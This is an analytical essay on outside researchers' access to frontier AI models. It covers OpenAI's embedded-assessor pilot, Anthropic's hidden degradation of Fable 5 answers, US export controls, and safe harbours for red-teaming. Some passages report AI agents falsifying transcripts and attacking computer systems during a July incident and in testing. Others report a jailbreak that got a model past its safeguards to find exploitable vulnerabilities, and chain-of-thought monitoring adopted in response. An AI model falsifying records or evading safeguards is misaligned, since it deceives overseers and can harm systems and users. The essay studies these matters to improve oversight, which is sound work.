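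Some terms have improved. In a sample contract that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers needed written approval to publish, and the terms of the agreement were confidential. Transluce can now report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain its limitations. This gives OpenAI more reason to grant access, because readers will know if it refuses.

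The four organisations also differ in how independent they are. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. It may improve safety, perhaps more directly than a public report would, but is closer to technical support than to independent scrutiny.

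### Reasons for the limits and objections to them

OpenAI's stated reasons for its limits on outside evaluators are mostly confidentiality, security and relevance. It says each assessor's access depends on what the evaluation needs, and it cited intellectual property for many of its redactions to METR's report. In 2025 it also said that sensitive kinds of access require strict security.

A company that has just lost control of its own agents should be careful about who can reach its systems, and publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. But security doesn't explain a complete ban on publishing results about internal-only models. METR's August report described one such model's behaviour at length, while OpenAI redacted details of how it had trained the model.

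Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But many AI safety researchers considered OpenAI's new safety programme far weaker than the company had promised. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

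OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz also welcomes the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the partners are credible. Both judgements seem right. The pilot gives outsiders more than they had in 2025, but clearly less than employees have.

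The pilot had produced little public evidence by early December. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin only then, and Apollo Research's list of research, which ran to 3 December, included no report from the pilot. Apollo says its team works under "scoped rules of access", and it is too early to tell how much those rules will limit the team's findings.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They haven't settled the details, so Altman could still keep his pledge, though late.

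### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI says that after the July attack it isolated its test environments better, restricted their internet access and temporarily stopped some training. It also began to require monitoring of chains of thought whenever a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools during training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

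The last two changes address problems that METR described in detail, and METR's work may have shaped them. But OpenAI had the same transcripts and had started to contain the damage nine days before it agreed to METR's investigation. OpenAI doesn't credit METR with any particular change. A break-in at another company would have been reason enough to act, so OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes anyway.

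No independent group has measured whether the changes worked, either. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and those protections existed before the attack.

METR contributed most clearly to public knowledge. Without its report, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI and Hugging Face, and might not have learned that agents were falsifying transcripts. Other developers can use that finding to check their own records, though nobody has yet shown that any have done so.

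In 2025 outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. If it did the same for the embedded assessors, readers could see which changes those assessors had asked for, though not whether OpenAI would have made them anyway.

### Deep access for a few, limited access for many

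The pilot would not amount to broad participation even if its assessors could see everything an employee can. OpenAI chose the four organisations, and in Transluce's case it also approves the individuals and decides whether they get more access. All four are working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring. None of their assignments concerns, for example, discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots, subjects that other outside researchers would be more likely to choose.

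Deep and broad access tend to reveal different flaws. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a flaw leaves traces only in training records, and that each of four embedded teams has a 40 percent chance of noticing it. If the teams work independently, at least one of them will find it with probability:

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

Two thousand people who can only use the finished product have no chance of finding a flaw that doesn't appear in ordinary use. If a flaw does appear in ordinary use, but only one tester in a thousand would notice it, a crowd of that size would probably find it, as with the public contests. Four testers would have about a 0.4 percent chance of finding it.

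The 87 percent figure is probably too high for real evaluators. Their misses may be correlated, and each of the four teams is looking at a different part of OpenAI's work, so only one may be in a position to find a given flaw.

The letter calls for deep access for several independent organisations, and more public information and wider forms of access for other researchers. It doesn't call for giving thousands of people unrestricted access to a developer's offices, which no developer could do. AI Evaluator Forum describes embedding as a complement to these efforts, not a replacement. Transluce, which benefits from the pilot, also supports more access for others.

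The July transcripts would be a good place to start. Three people had six days to study them and relied on an OpenAI model for most of the reading. More researchers could check METR's conclusions with other tools, and look for behaviour METR didn't have time to examine, if OpenAI removed the sensitive parts and shared the rest with them.

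## Limits on access to the strongest models

OpenAI restricted its embedded assessors partly for security reasons. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went further and restricted who could use some of the strongest models, or what they could use them for. The restrictions affected academics, safety researchers and a British government institute that tests models. The case for the restrictions is that people may want to steal or misuse the same models that researchers want to study, so fewer people should have access to them.

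### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but if a user asked it about hacking or dangerous biology, a classifier (a smaller AI system that detects risky requests) passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice.

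Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, lightly retraining the model, or steering the model's internal activity, much as OpenAI did in its experiments on emergent misalignment. The original system card, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, gave three examples of such requests: building the software for a model's initial training, building systems that train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips.

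Anthropic wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to stop the customers most willing to break those terms. It hid the safeguard for a more practical reason, which it explained in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms.

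According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected to weaken responses to about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened responses to roughly 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the true share was probably lower, but the effect on those organisations could still have been large.

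Researchers noticed within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected objections from people who disagree about much else. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that quietly gets less intelligent is "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology, and suspected that the company was protecting its market position. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance while the imbalance of power grew.

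Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than its rivals', and that may be true, but outsiders would have to trust the claim unless they had enough access to check it.

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within about two days. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and customers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card on 11 June, in which it maintained that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The company ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop altogether. Konwinski thought the bad decision mattered less than Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

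The secrecy was a particular problem for safety research. Suppose a university team had used Fable 5 to measure how much AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic's safeguards might have weakened the answers without the team knowing, and the team would have reported that the model was less capable, and so less worrying, than it was. Now the team would at least know that Opus 4.8 had answered instead. It still couldn't measure Fable 5's ability in the restricted areas, though METR could test that ability by arrangement with Anthropic.

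### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the US government went much further, applying export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

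Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it had a reason to play down the finding. But the government published no competing account of the danger, so its case is difficult to assess.

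Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reported that more than 30 people from industry and academia signed a letter asking the administration to restore access. The signers cited international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, wrote that the same tools can help attackers and defenders, so a shutdown takes them away from both.

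The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique over 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

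The Amazon report quickly led to a correction, but also to the loss of a research tool for almost three weeks, including for scientists who had nothing to do with hacking. Other researchers who find a flaw in a model may now wonder whether reporting it will get the model withdrawn.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that a committee of British MPs had warned that the country's scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim".

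### The British institute in September and December

The UK AI Security Institute often tests models before their release, and Anthropic's June system card includes the institute's results on the model it covers. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico, as cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

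Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the request was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense if a model can find holes in American networks. But the British institute belongs to a close ally, and its testers look for flaws US officials would want to know about.

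In October the US government changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access.

On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute tested them with safeguards off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's cooperation.

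These results are consistent with the September reports, which concerned different models, described a request to wait rather than a permanent ban, and came before the reversal. The December results show that the institute had special access to two strong OpenAI models by then, but not whether it got that access before release or ever tested the three models from September.

The episode shows the risk of relying on a few official testers, since a single request from one government could interrupt the work of probably the best-equipped public evaluator outside the United States. Outsiders also had trouble judging whether the request followed any settled rule, because the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

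### The security argument

The case for restricting access has three steps:

1. Some models and findings help attackers. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. It also judges that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.
2. Wider access raises the chance of misuse or theft. More users mean more people who might have bad intentions, and more copies of a model's weights mean more places to steal them from.
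3. Defenders may be unable to repair the weakness in time. Attackers need one working method, while defenders have to find the flaw, fix it and get the fix to everybody affected.

The British results are good evidence for the first step. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, though, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

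How much each additional researcher adds to the risk depends heavily on the kind of access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives its weights to several universities, and each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of having them stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 5 percent with ten universities and about 63 percent with 200. That is a strong reason not to give the weights of a dangerous model to every laboratory that asks. But researchers who use the model through an API never receive the weights, so adding more of them raises the risk of theft much less. The risk of misuse remains, and it depends on what the researchers can do that ordinary customers can't.

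Stopping academic researchers from testing a public AI product often does little or nothing to hinder attackers, who can buy the same subscription. It also removes some scrutiny of the product.

### What happens when someone publishes a software flaw

The best evidence for the third step comes from ordinary software, where researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing a flaw helps attackers more than defenders.

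*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a vulnerability publicly made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws. This supports the view that outsiders get faster corrections when they can go public.

Whether that is good for users depends on how much disclosure increases attacks. Let λ be the chance each day that the company releases a repair, and a the number of attacks per day. If both stay constant, the expected number of attacks before the repair is about a/λ. Suppose disclosure multiplies the repair rate by 2.5 and the attack rate by k:

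expected attacks = ka / 2.5λ = (k / 2.5) × (a / λ)

Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of repairing a secret flaw each day, and attackers use the flaw ten times a day. The repair takes 50 days on average, which allows an average of 500 attacks. Disclosure shortens the average wait to 20 days but may also increase the daily number of attacks. If that number doubles, there are 400 attacks on average before the repair, and if it quadruples, there are 800. Disclosure therefore reduces the total if it multiplies daily attacks by less than 2.5.

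The formula leaves out what happens after a repair is released, when many customers have yet to install it and attackers can use it to locate the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked after a previously unknown flaw was repaired, then declined. For flaws that were already public, repairs reduced attacks.

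Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, but earlier attacks probably do more damage because fewer people have protected themselves.

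They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. This is worrying in 2026, because AI tools now find real flaws faster than small teams such as curl's can repair them, which keeps the number of reports high almost every month.

These studies are fairly consistent. Publishing flaws puts pressure on companies to fix them, but publishing every detail immediately gives attackers a head start. The sensible compromise is to tell the company privately and set a deadline for going public, which keeps most of the pressure and gives defenders some time. However, the studies are observational, and people may disclose different kinds of flaw in different ways. The studies also predate AI tools that can help an attacker work out a flaw from its fix.

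This is a weak argument for stopping outsiders from looking for flaws, because all three studies examined how to handle flaws that somebody had already found. Stopping well-meaning researchers from looking would not stop attackers from doing so.

### Where AI differs from software

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had borrowed too much from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Disclosing these flaws often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same of AI research. They said the balance depends on factors such as whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to put in place.

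Software does well on the last two because a company can usually write a repair and send it to millions of computers. But many harms from AI work through people or institutions. If a researcher publishes a recipe for generating messages that trick elderly people into sending money, no update can make those people harder to trick. The repair rate in the formula above would stay close to zero however widely the researcher publicised the problem, so publication would mostly add attacks.

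This is a good argument against treating openness as automatically safe, but it doesn't show that AI research usually favours attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe didn't claim that it does. Knowing that a face classifier fails on darker-skinned women, for example, is of little use to a criminal. The discovery of emergent misalignment could help someone poison a model's training data, but it also helped Anthropic develop a remedy.

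Developers can update a closed model for every user at once, much like software. After the Amazon researchers found their bypass, Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they downloaded, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A detailed attack on a closed model may therefore be safe to publish after the developer has had time to respond, while the same attack on an open model may work for years.

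Anthropic has proposed a way to sort the dangerous findings from the rest, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
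- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the scale's first criterion, because other models could do the same things. A public scale like this could have made it harder to justify an emergency order without explanation. But Anthropic invited only "industry partners and model providers" to help draft it. These companies have an interest in keeping their jailbreaks out of the news, so they shouldn't be the only ones deciding which are too dangerous to discuss.

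### Barriers to good-faith research

Testing a safeguard means trying to break it, so well-meaning researchers can be penalized for behaving like attackers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. A researcher who asks a chatbot for instructions for making a weapon, to see whether it refuses, may lose the account. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

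Fear of losing access can hinder research more than the bans do. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delay work until somebody else has tried it, choose milder subjects than the ones that worry them, or share results only with close contacts. They also report an impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps people get into its research programmes. Most of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problems exist but not how common they are.

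"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend or restrict the researcher's account. Researchers need both, because either a lawsuit or a suspended account could stop their work.

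One objection to protecting researchers' accounts is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts deserve protection, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would also stop a company from excluding people because it dislikes their conclusions. But universities would have to vet people carefully, and some would do this better than others.

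A safe harbour only protects the access a researcher already has. In 2024 the main worry was that researchers' accounts would be banned. With Fable 5, a researcher can keep the account but receive answers from Opus 4.8 instead on the subjects where the newer model might be dangerous. Testing what Fable 5 would do without its classifiers requires access that a safe harbour doesn't provide.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. In a summary published alongside the paper, the researchers wrote that OpenAI had widened its legal protection to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though the exact scope was unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that companies can use to authorise good-faith AI research and exempt it from some of their terms. In June Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in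 Fable 5. These schemes make it safer to report certain flaws, but each company still decides who and what it protects.

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported that OpenAI would give academics free use of ChatGPT, starting with 10,000 people. This should help many of them. But a free account doesn't by itself give anyone protection from suspension, access to a model without its filters, or permission to test safeguards. Safety researchers may need all three, unlike a biologist who uses ChatGPT to analyse data.

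### A survey of independent researchers

*State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in October 2026, reports a survey of the coalition's members, who study technology without funding from large technology companies. Of the independent AI researchers surveyed, 72 percent named lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier. The survey also found that 55 percent of the researchers surveyed said their personal safety was getting worse.

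The coalition also describes large AI companies sending aggressive subpoenas to small non-profits, researchers facing possible deportation, and US funders afraid to support work on disinformation or discrimination. It argues that funding is moving from work on present harms to work on speculative ones. These pressures would reduce outside research even if every company offered a perfect safe harbour.

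The coalition didn't state in its announcement how many people responded, so the precision of the percentages is unknown. If 50 people responded, the 72 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points, even if they were a random sample. The members had joined a group that campaigns for more access, so they probably have stronger complaints than other researchers. But people who gave up on this work because of the obstacles are less likely to be members, so the survey would tend to miss them.

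"Lack of transparency" is also a broad term. It could mean that a company hides its training data, its usage records or the workings of its filters, none of which a safe harbour would reveal. The survey is decent evidence that many active independent researchers feel obstructed, but it can't show how many dangerous flaws went undiscovered as a result.

### Options between open and closed

Developers don't have to choose between releasing everything and admitting nobody. The main intermediate options reduce different risks:

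| Option | What outsiders can study | Protection against misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | The public product | Researchers follow agreed rules and gain no new capabilities | Filters may hide what the model can do |
| Vetted access | Versions with fewer safeguards | Somebody checks each user's identity and purpose | Whoever does the checking can exclude critics |
| Secure facility | Weights, internal activity or confidential records | Researchers can't take the sensitive material away | Few places, high costs and close supervision |
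| Delayed publication | Any of the above | Defenders get time to respond | Little help if no repair exists |

Vetted access grew quickly in 2026. In addition to working with cybersecurity partners, Anthropic announced a programme that gives approved biologists access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5. In September, it released the next version in the same two forms. Anthropic selects participants for what they can do with the model, such as defending software or developing medicines. A sociologist who wants to study whether Mythos 5 manipulates people would not obviously qualify for either programme.

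The June export controls show how badly vetting can go. Nationality is a poor indicator of whether someone is dangerous, and the order shut out foreign researchers at American universities along with everyone else. Vetting by an independent body, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would be fairer and probably safer. Longpre and colleagues suggested something similar for accounts, which a developer could extend to stronger models.

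A secure facility makes most sense for the weights of the most dangerous models, because one theft could be irreversible. A government institute could host visiting academics, who would run their experiments on its computers and leave with only the results. OpenAI's embedded assessors already work in a similar way, although the company chooses them. However, a building with room for 20 visitors can't replace the thousands of people who test public products.

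After the export controls, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It made no similar promise to universities or civil society groups. Government testers are valuable and can handle secrets that a campaign group can't. But they mostly look for threats to national security, and the September request showed that they can lose access for political reasons.

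Delayed publication is the easiest option and can be combined with any of the others. A researcher can tell the developer first, publish the general finding after a fixed period, and withhold the exact prompts if they still work. If the developer can't fix the flaw, waiting longer won't help, and the researcher has to decide whether publishing would help the public more than it would help attackers. Usually the researcher can warn the public without revealing how to exploit the flaw. Other researchers then can't fully check the result, so someone independent of the developer should see the details in confidence.
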